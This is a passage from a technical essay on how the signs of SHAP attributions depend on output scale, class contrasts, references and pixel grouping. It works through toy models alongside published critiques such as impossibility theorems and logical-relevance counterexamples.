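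The output can also be a yes-or-no decision. If the software accepts the target class at a probability of 0.55 or more, either patch alone is enough for a yes, and each gets +0.5. With a threshold of 0.97, only the image with patch 2 alone gets a yes, so patch 1 gets −0.5 and patch 2 gets +0.5. These values sum to zero because the complete image and the fully masked one both get a no.

SHAP values for a probability can be computed directly from the probabilities or converted from log-odds values, and the two methods can give different signs. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2021) generalises Deep SHAP with a rule that can do this conversion. For a single reference, the rule multiplies all the log-odds values by the same factor so that they sum to the change in probability. In the two-patch game the factor is 0.45/2.944, and the converted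 values are −0.10 for patch 1 and +0.55 for patch 2. They sum to 0.45, as efficiency requires, but the Shapley value for patch 1 computed directly from the probabilities is +0.03.

### When many references are averaged

Averaging over a reference distribution can give a feature's SHAP value opposite signs in log-odds and in probability, even when the model is additive in log-odds and the feature's marginal contribution on that scale is the same for every coalition. In the single-feature snout example, the middle grade has a SHAP value of −0.48 in log-odds but +0.03 in probability, because it gives a probability of 0.83 and the mean over the collection is 0.80.

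Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, explain how this happens. In their model, the log-odds are a constant plus two independent, normally distributed features with mean zero. Suppose the constant is 1 and the features have standard deviations of 2 and 1. An input with both features at their means has a probability of about 0.73, but the mean probability over all inputs is only about 0.64. The curve that converts log-odds to probability flattens towards the top, so raising the log-odds above their mean increases the probability less than lowering them by the same amount reduces it.

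Fixing a feature at a known value removes some of this variation, which tends to raise the expected probability. If the first feature is −0.2 and the second is 0, the first has a SHAP value of −0.2 in log-odds. By Kumar and Chandran's formulas, its SHAP value in probability is +0.03, because reducing the variation raises the expected probability more than the slightly below-average feature value lowers it.

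They also simulated a million inputs for each of several settings and counted how often the signs differed between log-odds and probability. With a mean log-odds of zero and standard deviations of 2 and 1, the signs differed for 6.45% of inputs. Raising the mean to 1 increased the share to 10.71%. With the mean at zero, the share was 0.00% when the features barely varied and 21.34% when they varied so much that almost every probability was near 0 or 1. These rates apply to a two-feature model with normally distributed inputs, and the rates for an image classifier could be much higher or lower.

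Kumar and Chandran advise choosing the output scale based on how the model is used. A bank that estimates default rates should explain probabilities, and a bank that accepts or rejects applicants should explain decisions. For questions of evidence, the answer in the previous section was to average the probabilities over the absent features and then convert the result to log-odds.

### One region, three classes

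So far the target class has stayed the same. An image classifier scores every class, so each region of the image has a SHAP value for every class. If the scores are probabilities, a region's SHAP values sum to zero across the classes.

To prove this, let $v_c(S)$ be the probability of class $c$ when only the features in $S$ are present. The probabilities of all the classes sum to 1, whichever features are present. By additivity, the sum of a feature's SHAP values over the classes is its value in the sum of the games:

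$$\sum_c \phi_i(v_c) = \phi_i\Big(\sum_c v_c\Big) = \phi_i(1) = 0$$

The last step holds because no feature can change a payoff that is always 1. The proof works for single-reference, interventional and conditional removal if every class uses the same references.

As an example, take a photograph with two regions, some grey fur and a collar. Let $F$ and $C$ be 1 when the fur and the collar are visible and 0 when they are masked. The classifier has three logits:

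$$z_{\text{dog}} = 2F + 3C, \qquad z_{\text{wolf}} = 3F, \qquad z_{\text{cat}} = 0$$

The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by their sum. When both regions are masked, each class has a probability of 1/3. When both are visible, the probability of "dog" is 0.88. The SHAP values of the probabilities are:

| Class | Fur | Collar |
|---|---|---|
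| Dog | −0.05 | +0.60 |
| Wolf | +0.22 | −0.44 |
| Cat | −0.17 | −0.16 |
| Sum over classes | 0 | 0 |

A region that is red for one class must be blue for at least one other. With two classes, the maps are identical except that red and blue are swapped. With 1,000 classes, a plot usually shows only a few, and the negative values that balance a red region may be spread thinly over hundreds of classes not shown.

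The fur gets a negative (blue) attribution for the probability of "dog" because it raises the dog logit by 2 but the wolf logit by 3. If "wolf" were not among the classes, the fur would raise the probability of "dog". The sign of a probability attribution therefore depends on the classifier's other classes.

### A logit has no fixed zero

Many explanations use the logit of the target class instead of its probability. Sarpong and Commey define the output this way for problems with several classes. In the example, the SHAP values for the dog logit are +2 for the fur and +3 for the collar, so both would be red.

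Subtracting $3F$ from all three logits multiplies their exponentials by the same factor, which cancels in the softmax, so every probability stays the same for every combination of visible regions. But the dog logit is now $-F + 3C$, and the fur has a SHAP value of −1. Efficiency still holds, with the values now summing to 2 instead of 5.

The same argument works for any classifier. If $g$ is any function of the input, adding $g$ to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, and by additivity it changes each SHAP value by the SHAP value of $g$:

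$$\phi_i(z_c + g) = \phi_i(z_c) + \phi_i(g)$$

Since $g$ is arbitrary, we can choose it to make a feature's SHAP value for a single logit positive or negative without changing what the classifier predicts. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) made this argument about gradients in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* and called individual logits "meaningless on their own". *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) describes the same effect in two models that are equivalent near an input but have very different gradient maps before the softmax.

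A defender of logits could object that a trained network has particular logits, with no arbitrary function added to them. Srinivas and Fleuret found the regular structure of real gradient maps puzzling for this reason. They suggest an explanation that treats a logit as the logarithm of an unnormalised density, which measures how typical the image is of its class. Masking a region might then lower the dog logit because the masked image looks less like a photograph of anything, even if "dog" remains just as probable. They recommend that pixel-removal tests track changes in probability or accuracy as well as in logits.

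### Competition between classes

In *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, Gupta and Arora (2019) noticed a symptom of this problem when a network classified a handwritten 3. For each of several digits, they multiplied every pixel by the gradient of that digit's logit and mapped the results. Many pixels were red in more than one map. They interpret completeness as allowing a pixel's scores to be treated as votes, with positive scores supporting a label and negative ones opposing it. In their view, a pixel with a positive score for the predicted label but a higher score for another effectively supports the other label.

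Their remedy keeps a positive pixel in a label's map only if it scores higher there than in every other map, and a negative pixel only if it scores lower. It sets all other pixels to zero. With the logit SHAP values in the example, this rule removes the fur from the dog map, where it scores 2, and keeps it in the wolf map, where it scores 3. This matches the fur's effect on the probabilities better than showing it in red in both maps.

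But the rule still depends on the sign of a single logit's attribution. Subtracting $3F$ changes the fur's scores to −1 for "dog", 0 for "wolf" and −3 for "cat". The wolf map loses its red region, although the probability of "wolf" does not change. The ranking of the scores also stays the same.

The difference between two logits removes the ambiguity completely, because anything added to both cancels. It also has a clear meaning:

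$$z_a - z_b = \log \frac{p_a}{p_b}$$

This is the log-odds of class $a$ against class $b$ when the choice is between those two. By additivity, its SHAP values are the values for $z_a$ minus the values for $z_b$, so if you already have both maps, you can just subtract the second from the first. In the example, the fur gets −1 for "dog" against "wolf" and +2 for "dog" against "cat", both before and after the shift.

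The cat logit happened to be zero originally, so the fur's +2 for the dog logit was implicitly a contrast with "cat". Subtracting $3F$ made the wolf logit zero instead, so the map became a contrast with "wolf".

In the SHAP notebook's explanation of the egret photograph, red superpixels on the neck can't show why the network scored "egret" above "heron", because the neck might raise the "heron" score just as much. Mapping the difference between the SHAP values for "egret" and those for each rival class could test the explanation.

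*Explaining a probabilistic prediction on the simplex with Shapley compositions* (Noé, Perelló-Nieto and colleagues, 2024) represents the contrasts between all the classes together, by replacing a feature's single number with a set of proportions over the classes. The paper argues that explaining each class separately ignores the ratios between the probabilities. For the fur, the proportions of dog, wolf and cat are $e^2 : e^3 : 1$, or about 7.4 to 20.1 to 1, and for the collar they are about 20.1 to 1 to 1. Multiplying the baseline probabilities by both sets and rescaling the results to sum to 1 gives the classifier's prediction.

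Noé and colleagues prove that these proportions, which they call Shapley compositions, are the only ones that satisfy linearity, symmetry and a multiplicative form of efficiency. They compare the multiplication to a Bayesian update, in which a prior times a likelihood gives a posterior. The fur favours "dog" over "cat" by 7.4 to 1 and "wolf" over "dog" by 2.7 to 1, so it has no single sign for "dog". Shapley compositions are harder to display, because three classes need a two-dimensional plot and 1,000 classes would need 999 dimensions.

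### What the defenders reply

Defenders of SHAP can accept all of these reversals and deny that they are a defect. Chen and colleagues, two of whom introduced SHAP, call the choice of references a useful parameter that changes the question. Their example is a model's prediction of whether a 74-year-old man will die within fifteen years. His age and sex have large effects when the reference is the general population, but when it is other men over 60, his sex has no effect, his age matters less, and his physical activity matters much more. They argue that an epidemiologist would rarely compare such a man with the general population.

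They also looked at a group of men aged 62 to 75. When the references came from the same group, the values for age centred on zero, so age raised the predicted risk for some of the men and lowered it for others. A 65-year-old can be both old for the general population and young for that group. Words like "tall" and "expensive" also depend on a comparison, and people use them without confusion when the comparison is clear.

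Chen and colleagues recommend choosing references by grouping people according to meaningful characteristics they can't change, such as age and sex. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest something similar for an applicant refused a loan. If the reference has the same age as the applicant, age gets an attribution of zero and the explanation covers only features the applicant could change.

Once an analyst has fixed the reference, the removal method, the output scale and the class contrast, the exact SHAP value has one sign, and anyone with the model can check it. This is a good reply to the charge that the sign is arbitrary, but only if the viewer knows what was fixed. The usual captions for red and blue pixels leave out all of these choices. An analyst can also pick the reference after seeing the results, and in a linear model this can give any feature with a non-zero weight either sign.

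The reply is harder to apply to photographs than to patients. A doctor might want to compare a patient with other men over 60, but few people looking at a picture of a dog want to know why its score differs from a blurred copy's. A contrast between classes is often easier to choose, because the viewer usually has a plausible alternative in mind, such as a wolf.

Sarpong and Commey's survey proposes a ten-item checklist for papers that use attributions. It asks authors to state the output (for example, a logit or a probability), the features, the reference, the value function and the sampling method, and whether the plot shows signed, clipped or rescaled values. For signs, the checklist needs two additions. Authors who explain a logit should name the class it is contrasted with, and they should report how far a feature's contributions vary around the average. For the two-patch image, assuming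 that the classifier has only two classes, a sufficient statement would be:

| What to state | Two-patch image |
|---|---|
| Output and scale | Log-odds, with Shapley values computed directly on that scale |
| Class contrast | The target class against the only other class |
| Reference | The same image with both patches masked, log-odds 0 |
| Removal | One fixed fill for each masked patch |
| Sampling | None; both orders of entry computed exactly |
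| Display | Signed values, with one colour scale for both patches |
| SHAP values | Patch 1: −0.62; patch 2: +3.57 |
| Range of marginal contributions | Patch 1: −1.65 to +0.41; patch 2: +2.54 to +4.60 |

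## Whether the sign tells what would change the prediction

A rejected loan applicant usually wants to know what would change the decision. They could be asking what happens to the score if a feature's value goes up or down, or whether the decision depends on the feature at all. The sign of a SHAP value alone doesn't answer either question, though it may seem to because each value has a direction and is in the units of the score.

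### Raising a feature with a positive value

A model with one feature, $f(x) = 10x - x^2$, outputs $80 - 64 = 16$ at the input $x = 8$ and 0 at the reference $x = 0$. With only one feature, efficiency requires its SHAP value to equal the difference between these outputs, which is +16. Yet raising $x$ to 9 lowers the output to 9, and lowering $x$ to 7 raises the output to 21.

The output rises until $x = 5$ and then falls. The value +16 compares the outputs at 8 and 0 and doesn't take into account the slope at 8, which is −6. The sign correctly indicates that returning the feature to 0 would lower the output, but it doesn't show how a small step in either direction would change the output.

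This happens even in the earlier linear rent model, where a flat of 60 square metres had a SHAP value of −120 euros for its area, although more space raises the rent. To recover the weight of 12 euros per square metre, a reader has to divide −120 by the flat's difference from the average area, −10 square metres, so the minus sign alone isn't enough.

The same correction gives the direction of the effect, though not its size, in any model that is monotone in the feature. This means that either raising the feature never lowers the output, or raising it never increases the output, whatever the other features are. If such a feature has a positive SHAP value, raising it never lowers the output when the feature is above its reference, and never increases the output when it is below. With a black reference, no pixel is below its reference, so the sign alone would give the direction if the classifier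 were monotone in every pixel. But there is no reason to expect this of an image classifier. Brightening a pixel of a dog's black nose is unlikely to have the same kind of effect as brightening a pixel of a white background.

### Four models and two attributions

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that the problem affects a whole family of methods. Four simple models show why. Each outputs 16 at $x = 8$ and is a straight line with slope +6 or −6 between $x = 7$ and $x = 9$. Another straight line connects its output at $x = 7$ to its output at the reference, $x = 0$.

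| Slope near $x = 8$ | Output at $x = 9$ | Output at the reference | SHAP value |
|---|---|---|---|
| +6 | 22 | 0 | +16 |
| +6 | 22 | 32 | −16 |
| −6 | 10 | 0 | +16 |
| −6 | 10 | 32 | −16 |

A SHAP value of either +16 or −16 is compatible with a model that rises at $x = 8$ and with one that falls. If the output at the reference were 16, the SHAP value would be zero for either slope, so a value of zero doesn't show that the feature has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a clinical-trials study by Liu and others that treated Shapley values near zero as showing that eligibility criteria had no effect on the hazard ratio, a measure of patients' relative survival.

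The theorem applies to attribution methods that are complete (another word for efficient) and linear. Linear means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model. Interventional SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients if the model is smooth enough.

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the reading of an attribution as a statistical test. The user knows the input and the references but sees nothing of the model except its attributions, and has to choose between two hypotheses about its behaviour near the input. The null hypothesis might be that the output rises with the feature, and the alternative that it falls. The user's rule $h$ gives, for every possible set of attributions $\Phi$, the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis. Two numbers measure how good the rule is:

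$$\mathrm{Spec}(h) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{F}_0} \left[1 - h(\Phi(f))\right], \qquad \mathrm{Sens}(h) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{F}_1} h(\Phi(f))$$

Here $\mathcal{F}_0$ contains the models for which the null hypothesis is true and $\mathcal{F}_1$ those for which the alternative is true. Specificity is the probability of correctly keeping the null hypothesis, and sensitivity is the probability of correctly rejecting it. Each takes its lowest value over all the models in question, which is what inf means. Flipping a coin scores 0.5 on both, and always rejecting scores 0 and 1. The theorem states that for any complete and linear method and any rule,

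$$\mathrm{Spec}(h) + \mathrm{Sens}(h) \le 1$$

which a user can achieve without looking at the attributions.

The proof needs one model from each set with the same attributions, such as the rising and the falling model with a value of +16. The rule receives the same input for both, so it rejects with the same probability $t$. It is right about the rising model with probability $1 - t$ and about the falling model with probability $t$. Specificity is therefore at most $1 - t$ and sensitivity at most $t$, so their sum is at most 1.

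One can find such a pair for any two behaviours near the input by changing the model far from the input until the expected output gives the required attribution. The references must include some values of the feature outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about, since otherwise there is nowhere to make the change. The class of possible models must also include the changed models, which are piecewise linear away from the input. Networks built from ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged) meet this condition if they are large enough.

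The same models work with several features if they ignore the others. The ignored features get zero attribution by linearity and completeness, so all the models' attributions still match. The counterexamples also contain no interactions. Additivity makes a SHAP value equal to the effect of replacing the feature with its reference value (or the average effect, with many references), but the sign still doesn't indicate a direction of change.

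### What "random guessing" covers

According to Bilodeau and colleagues, these methods can fail to improve on random guessing. The theorem covers every rule for reading the attributions, including rules that use their sizes and the feature's distance from its reference. It applies whether the question is if the output rises or falls, or if it responds to the feature at all.

The theorem doesn't imply that the sign is wrong for half of all trained networks. Specificity and sensitivity describe the least favourable model in the class, so a rule that worked for 99% of the networks people train could still have no guarantee. It also leaves open whether someone who knows more about the model, for example that it is monotone, could use the attributions successfully. The proof is for interventional SHAP. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for conditional removal but leave it to future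 work.

The theorem is also consistent with the interpretation that a feature raised the output relative to the reference. In all four models, the SHAP value equals the output minus the reference's output.

Bilodeau and colleagues also prove a result about averages over models instead of the worst case. They consider one-feature models of the form $f(x) = ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution, and explain the output at $x = 1$. If the references' average value of $x^n$ is between 0.5 and 1, the sign of the attribution differs from the sign of the slope with a probability between 0.25 and 0.5. The proof also assumes that the references have a mean of zero, which the statement of the result omits. For example, with $a = 1$, $n = 2$ and a mean square of 0.75, the output at $x = 1$ is 0 and the expected output is 0.75, so the attribution is −0.75 although the slope is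 +1.

For small enough steps, the gradient gives the direction in which the prediction would change. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that a test based on the gradient can have perfect sensitivity and specificity for detecting whether a model responds to a sufficiently small change in a feature. In the quadratic example, the gradient at $x = 8$ is −6, which gives the right direction for small changes. But it is a poor guide to large ones. Extending that slope to $x = 0$ predicts that the output rises by 48, when it falls by 16.

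For changes of moderate size, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend evaluating the model at the changed inputs. In their example, they test whether a 5% change in the pixel values of a ten-pixel watermark can move the output by more than 1%. If the output can't change faster than the pixels do, about 20,000 evaluations are enough for perfect specificity and a sensitivity above 90%, but this number grows exponentially with the number of features. For a single proposed change, such as raising $x$ from 8 to 9, one extra evaluation shows exactly how the prediction changes.

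### Tests on trained networks

The theorem allows for models that training might never produce, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested ordinary networks. They used five tabular datasets, including ones on credit approval and the age of abalone, and three image datasets: handwritten digits, clothing, and small colour photographs from CIFAR-10. For each dataset they trained ten networks and explained 20 test inputs. They then varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in each direction and recorded how the output changed.

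One task was to determine from the attribution whether raising or lowering a feature gave a higher output on average. The other was to find the features that the output was unusually sensitive to. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients and two other local methods did much better on some of the tabular tasks, but every method was close to random guessing on images.

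The result for the direction task is weaker evidence than it looks. The test used the rule that raising the feature would help whenever the attribution exceeded a threshold, regardless of whether the feature was above or below its reference. This rule would fail even on the rent model, where small flats get negative attributions and large flats get positive ones, although extra space raises the rent of both. Bilodeau and colleagues note that every method recovers a linear model's behaviour exactly, but with SHAP this requires the feature's distance from its reference as well as the attribution.

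The comparison of two references for Integrated Gradients fits this explanation. Attributions generally worked better with each feature's minimum as the reference than with zero, which was the mean for the tabular data. With the minimum, no feature is below its reference, so one source of misleading signs disappears. Some of SHAP's poor performance may therefore come from how the test used the values. This still matters for red and blue pixels, because people who read the colours don't usually correct for the reference either.

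The image experiments don't show a problem specific to SHAP, since gradients did no better. They also tested individual pixels, with ten sampled for each test, while the software estimated SHAP values by masking groups of pixels. Changing one pixel by at most 10% is very different from masking a region, and few viewers looking at a red patch have such a small change in mind.

### A patient who gets older

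Doctors and applicants often see more than one SHAP value. A dependence plot shows one feature's SHAP values for many people, and a rising curve seems to indicate that the prediction rises with the feature. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2026) examines this inference using a model that predicts heart disease. A 43-year-old patient has a SHAP value of −0.22 for age, and most patients of about that age have values between −0.3 and −0.1. At 53, the value is around zero.

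Günther and colleagues show that a doctor can be wrong to draw any of three conclusions from a patient's SHAP value for age: that similar patients have similar values, that this patient's predicted risk would be higher at 53, and that the risk generally rises with age. In one example, patients with nearly the same age and similar records have SHAP values for age of both signs. In another, these values rise with age across a group of similar patients, but raising one patient's age with the rest of the record fixed lowers the prediction.

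This second failure is possible because changing a patient's age can also change the SHAP values of the other features. Consider a toy risk score

$$f = 0.3A - 0.4AB$$

where $A$ is +1 for an older patient and −1 for a younger one, and $B$ is +1 for a positive exercise test and −1 for a negative one. All four combinations are equally common among the references, so the expected output is zero. The term $0.3A$ goes to age, and each feature gets half of the interaction term. For a patient with a positive test:

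| | Younger | Older | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP value for age | −0.1 | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| SHAP value for the test | +0.2 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| Output minus expected output | +0.1 | −0.1 | −0.2 |

The SHAP value for age goes from negative to positive as the patient gets older, while the risk score falls. Efficiency still holds in every column because the test's SHAP value falls by more than the age value rises, but a plot of the age values alone doesn't show that fall.

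The inference from the plot is valid if each SHAP value depends only on its own feature, and Günther and colleagues point out that this happens exactly when the model is additive. Real models rarely are, so they define an approximate, local version. A feature's SHAP value is approximately invariant to changes in the other features within a region $U$ if

$$\mathbb{E}_{X \sim U}\left[\operatorname{Var}\left(\phi_j(X) \mid X_j\right)\right] \le \varepsilon$$

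The expression measures how much the SHAP value varies among people in the region who share the same value of feature $j$, averaged over the values of that feature. They prove that if this expression is at most $\varepsilon$ for all $d$ features, an additive model fits the original one within the region with a mean squared error of at most $d^2\varepsilon$. In the toy score, the variance is 0.04 for both features, so the bound is $4 \times 0.04 = 0.16$. The additive model from their theorem is $0.3A$, and its error is exactly 0.16, so the bound can't be lowered in general.

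The bound is loose when there are many features. For an image of 784 pixels, $d^2$ is 614,656, and the variances would have to be tiny for the theorem to guarantee anything useful. Günther and colleagues apply it only to tabular data.

Even when the condition holds, the slope of the dependence plot, not the sign of one SHAP value, shows which way the prediction would change. In the quadratic example, the plot has the same shape as $10x - x^2$. At $x = 8$ it is above zero and falling, so the SHAP value is positive but a small increase in $x$ would lower the prediction.

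Günther and colleagues propose that the provider of an explanation attach an explanation card stating which conclusions are valid. In their example, the card covers the patient's 50 nearest neighbours in the data. The software varies each neighbour's age, keeping everything else fixed, and the card shows the smallest and largest resulting changes in the prediction alongside the dependence plot. If the band between them is wide, the doctor shouldn't use the plot to predict the effect of age. The band is a direct answer to the doctor's question, and the software gets it by evaluating the model at other ages, without SHAP values, which is also Bilodeau and colleagues' remedy.

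### Features a decision can do without

For a yes-or-no decision, one can also ask which features were enough to settle it. Logicians have an exact way to define this. Let $\kappa$ be a classifier that outputs a class, and let $x$ be the input. An abductive explanation is a set of features $S$ whose actual values guarantee the decision, whatever values the other features take:

$$\kappa(z) = \kappa(x) \quad \text{for every input } z \text{ with } z_S = x_S$$

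An abductive explanation shows why the model chose this class. It is a set of features whose actual values guarantee the prediction whatever values the other features take, and it is minimal, so dropping any feature loses the guarantee. A contrastive explanation shows why the model didn't choose another class. It is a minimal set of features that can be altered to change the decision while all the others keep their actual values. Every feature that appears in an explanation of one kind also appears in one of the other kind, and a feature that appears in none is irrelevant to the decision.

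*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) shows that irrelevant features can have non-zero Shapley values. One of its classifiers has three yes-or-no features and outputs 1 if the first and at least one of the other two are present. For illustration, this could be a dog detector that requires a muzzle and either a collar or a leash. A photograph shows a leash but no muzzle or collar, so the output is 0.

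The missing muzzle guarantees this decision, and adding a muzzle would change it. The muzzle is therefore the only feature in any explanation of either kind, and the collar and the leash are irrelevant. Huang and Marques-Silva treat all combinations of features as equally likely, so interventional and conditional removal agree. The leash makes these marginal contributions:

| What is already known | Expected output | Expected output once the leash is known | Change | Weight |
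|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3/8 | 1/2 | +1/8 | 1/3 |
| No muzzle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/6 |
| No collar | 1/4 | 1/2 | +1/4 | 1/6 |
| No muzzle and no collar | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |

The weighted sum is 1/12, or +0.083. The muzzle gets −0.417 and the collar −0.042. The three values add up to −0.375, which is the output (0) minus the expected output (3/8). The leash gets a positive value because it would make a dog more likely if nobody had yet looked for a muzzle.

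Huang and Marques-Silva prove that such classifiers exist for any number of features from three up. In another of their examples, a relevant feature has a Shapley value of zero. A system has two cameras and a switch, and it outputs camera 2's reading if the switch is on and camera 1's if it is off. Both cameras detect a dog and the switch is on. The switch is relevant because its position and camera 2's reading together guarantee the output. But learning the switch's position lowers the expected output by 1/4 if only camera 1's reading is known and raises it by 1/4 if only camera 2's is known. These changes have equal weight, so the switch's Shapley value is zero.

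In *Explainability is NOT a Game*, Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) give a case in which an irrelevant feature has the largest SHAP value. Their classifier outputs 1 only if feature 1 is off and exactly one of three other features is on. When all four are off, the output is 0, and feature 1 is irrelevant because the output would be 0 whether it was on or off. Yet feature 1 gets +0.17, while the others get −0.12 each.

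A survey of all 65,534 non-constant classifiers with four yes-or-no features shows how often this happens. In 99.67% of them, at least one input had an irrelevant feature with a non-zero value. In 61.72%, an irrelevant feature had a larger absolute value than a relevant one for some input, and in 1.90% it had the largest of all. But of the roughly one million inputs, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for at most 10% and came first for at most 0.16%. The survey also counts every truth table equally, and most don't resemble anything a person would train.

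### Does the sign help?

In the dog detector, the muzzle's negative value matches the decision and the leash's positive value opposes it. Huang and Marques-Silva anticipate and reject the defence that the leash pushed towards "dog" but the missing muzzle outweighed it. An irrelevant feature such as the leash is in no contrastive explanation, so changing the decision never requires altering it. They therefore think it makes no sense to read its sign as a push towards the other class. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, add that the smallest sets of changes that alter a classifier's decision never include an irrelevant feature.

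This is true of the features one has to change, but the features one leaves alone matter too. Adding a muzzle makes the detector output "dog" only because the photograph already contains a leash. Without the leash, one would have to make two changes instead of one, adding a collar or a leash as well as the muzzle. Similarly, because feature 1 in the four-feature classifier is off, switching on any one of the other three changes the output. If feature 1 were on, no single change would be enough. The leash and feature 1 both have positive values and never lower the expected output, whichever other features are known.

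The same happens in the two-patch image with the decision threshold of 0.97, where patch 2 had a SHAP value of +0.5. While patch 1 is visible, the answer is no whether or not patch 2 is masked. Masking patch 1 changes the answer to yes, but only if patch 2 is visible.

So the sign has a sensible meaning in these examples, but it can't separate the features the decision depends on from the others. In 55.03% of the four-feature classifiers, Marques-Silva and Huang found an input with a relevant and an irrelevant feature whose SHAP values had the same sign. In the photograph with the leash, the collar's −0.042 has the same sign as the muzzle's −0.417, although the missing collar made no difference once the muzzle was missing.

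### Scores that respect relevance

Irrelevant features get non-zero Shapley values because of the value function, and a different value function gives them zero. Let $v(S)$ be 1 if the actual values of the features in $S$ guarantee the decision, and 0 otherwise. If a set containing an irrelevant feature guarantees the decision, the set still guarantees it without that feature, because the set contains an abductive explanation, which never includes an irrelevant feature. The feature therefore never changes $v$, and its Shapley value is zero by the dummy axiom.

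| Example | SHAP values | Shapley values for the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph with a leash | Muzzle −0.417, collar −0.042, leash +0.083 | Muzzle 1, collar 0, leash 0 |
| Two cameras and a switch | Camera 1 +0.125, camera 2 +0.375, switch 0 | Camera 1 1/6, camera 2 2/3, switch 1/6 |
| Four-feature classifier | Feature 1 +0.17, each other feature −0.12 | Feature 1 0, each other feature 1/3 |

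Both columns satisfy efficiency for their own payoffs. The values for the guarantee always sum to 1, and relevant features always get more than zero. But no value can be negative, because fixing more features never destroys a guarantee. The correction therefore removes the distinction between positive and negative values that a red and blue map is supposed to show. The scores measure how much a feature helped to settle the decision, so a feature that favours the other class gets zero or a positive number like any other feature.

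Bienvenu, Figueira and Lafourcade (2025), in *Shapley Revisited*, make a related proposal for deciding which facts in a database are responsible for the answer to a query. Researchers had been using a game whose value is 1 if a set of facts yields the answer and 0 if it doesn't. Bienvenu and colleagues instead find every minimal set of facts that yields the answer and give each set a weight that depends on its size. A fact's score is the sum of the weights of the sets that contain it. They prove that every score of this type is also the Shapley value of some game. If we apply this to the minimal guaranteeing sets in the camera example, and each set's weight is one over its size, camera 2 gets 1, and camera 1 and the switch get 1/2 each.

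Like Sundararajan and Najmi, they don't accept the uniqueness theorem as an argument for one particular score. For the usual database game, they consider only two of the four axioms clearly desirable. They also suggest adapting their scores to fix some of the problems with SHAP, although these would be harder to compute.

The choice of game also explains some of the criticism of SHAP. Huang and Marques-Silva present a classifier with four classes, numbered 0 to 3, to answer the objection that their counterexamples were all yes-or-no classifiers. The classifier outputs class 1 whenever feature 1 is present, so for an input with only feature 1 present, that feature alone determines the prediction. Their formula for $v$ averages the outputs, which here are class numbers, so feature 1 gets a Shapley value of −0.04 and the two irrelevant features get −0.17 and −0.29.

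However, an average of class numbers has no meaning, and numbering the classes in reverse would reverse every sign. Image software explains the score of one target class instead. If the payoff is 1 for class 1 and 0 for any other class, feature 1 gets +0.5 and the irrelevant features get zero. This counterexample therefore depends on an output that nobody should explain with SHAP. The yes-or-no examples don't have this weakness, because their output is already the score of a target class.

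### Different questions, different answers

Defenders of SHAP can reply to Bilodeau and colleagues that SHAP compares an output with a reference and was never meant to predict the effect of a small change. In the quadratic example, +16 is the correct difference between the output at 8 and the output at 0. This is a good defence of the number, but it leaves the applicant's question unanswered. Anyone who offers SHAP values as advice about what to change also needs the direct evaluations.

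A similar reply applies to Huang and Marques-Silva. Logical relevance and average contribution are different notions, so showing that they disagree doesn't refute either. Huang and Marques-Silva acknowledge that the disagreement might not be a serious problem in itself, but they argue that a feature with no role in guaranteeing or changing a decision should have no importance. That is true if importance means being needed for this decision, but not if it means making the class more likely when only part of the input is known, as the leash does.

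Relevance also discards a lot of information. It treats a decision as guaranteed only if no combination of values for the remaining features, even one that never occurs, could change it, and it doesn't distinguish a score just above the threshold from one far above it. In a photograph, the remaining pixels could take any values, including those of a photograph of something else, so a guarantee would probably need most of the pixels. A great many pixels would then be relevant, and a viewer would learn little from a map of them about why the classifier chose "dog".

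## What tests on images and sound show about signed attributions

A dark grey pixel can belong to a dog's nose, a wet road or a shadow, and only the pixels around it show which. Most of a pixel's effect on a classifier therefore depends on what else is visible, which tends to make its marginal contributions conflict. Changing how the pixels are grouped, what replaces the hidden ones or how many coalitions are sampled can also reverse the sign of a small value in a photograph's SHAP map.

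### Grouping pixels

Suppose three pixels of an image affect the score for "dog". Pixels $a$ and $b$ are dark spots that look like dirt when the rest of the face is hidden. Pixel $c$ is a third spot, and when all three are visible they look like two eyes and a nose.

| Visible pixels | Score for "dog" |
|---|---|
| None, or $c$ alone | 0.500 |
| $a$ alone, or $b$ alone | 0.325 |
| $a$ and $c$, or $b$ and $c$ | 0.325 |
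| $a$ and $b$ | 0.150 |
| All three | 0.750 |

Uncovering $a$ lowers the score by 0.175 unless $b$ and $c$ are both visible already, in which case it raises the score by 0.425. Pixel $a$ enters last in a third of the orders, so

$$\phi_a = \tfrac{2}{3}(-0.175) + \tfrac{1}{3}(0.425) = +0.025$$

Pixel $b$ also gets +0.025 and $c$ gets +0.20, for a total of 0.25.

Suppose the software treats $a$ and $b$ as one superpixel. It lowers the score by 0.35 when it enters before $c$ and raises it by 0.25 when it enters after $c$, so its SHAP value is −0.05. Pixel $c$ gets +0.30, and the total is still 0.25. The two spots are faintly red on a map of pixels and faintly blue on a map of superpixels, although the classifier, image, fill and output scale are the same.

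The dividends explain the reversal. Each dark spot costs 0.175 by itself, and the three pixels together bring a gain of 0.60. As separate pixels, $a$ and $b$ receive two of three equal shares of that gain, or 0.40, which outweighs their combined cost of 0.35. As a superpixel they receive one of two shares, or 0.30, which doesn't. In general, if a gain $D$ arises only when $m$ pixels inside a region and $k$ features outside it are all visible, the region receives

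$$\frac{m}{m+k}\,D \ \text{ as separate pixels, but } \ \frac{1}{1+k}\,D \ \text{ as one superpixel.}$$

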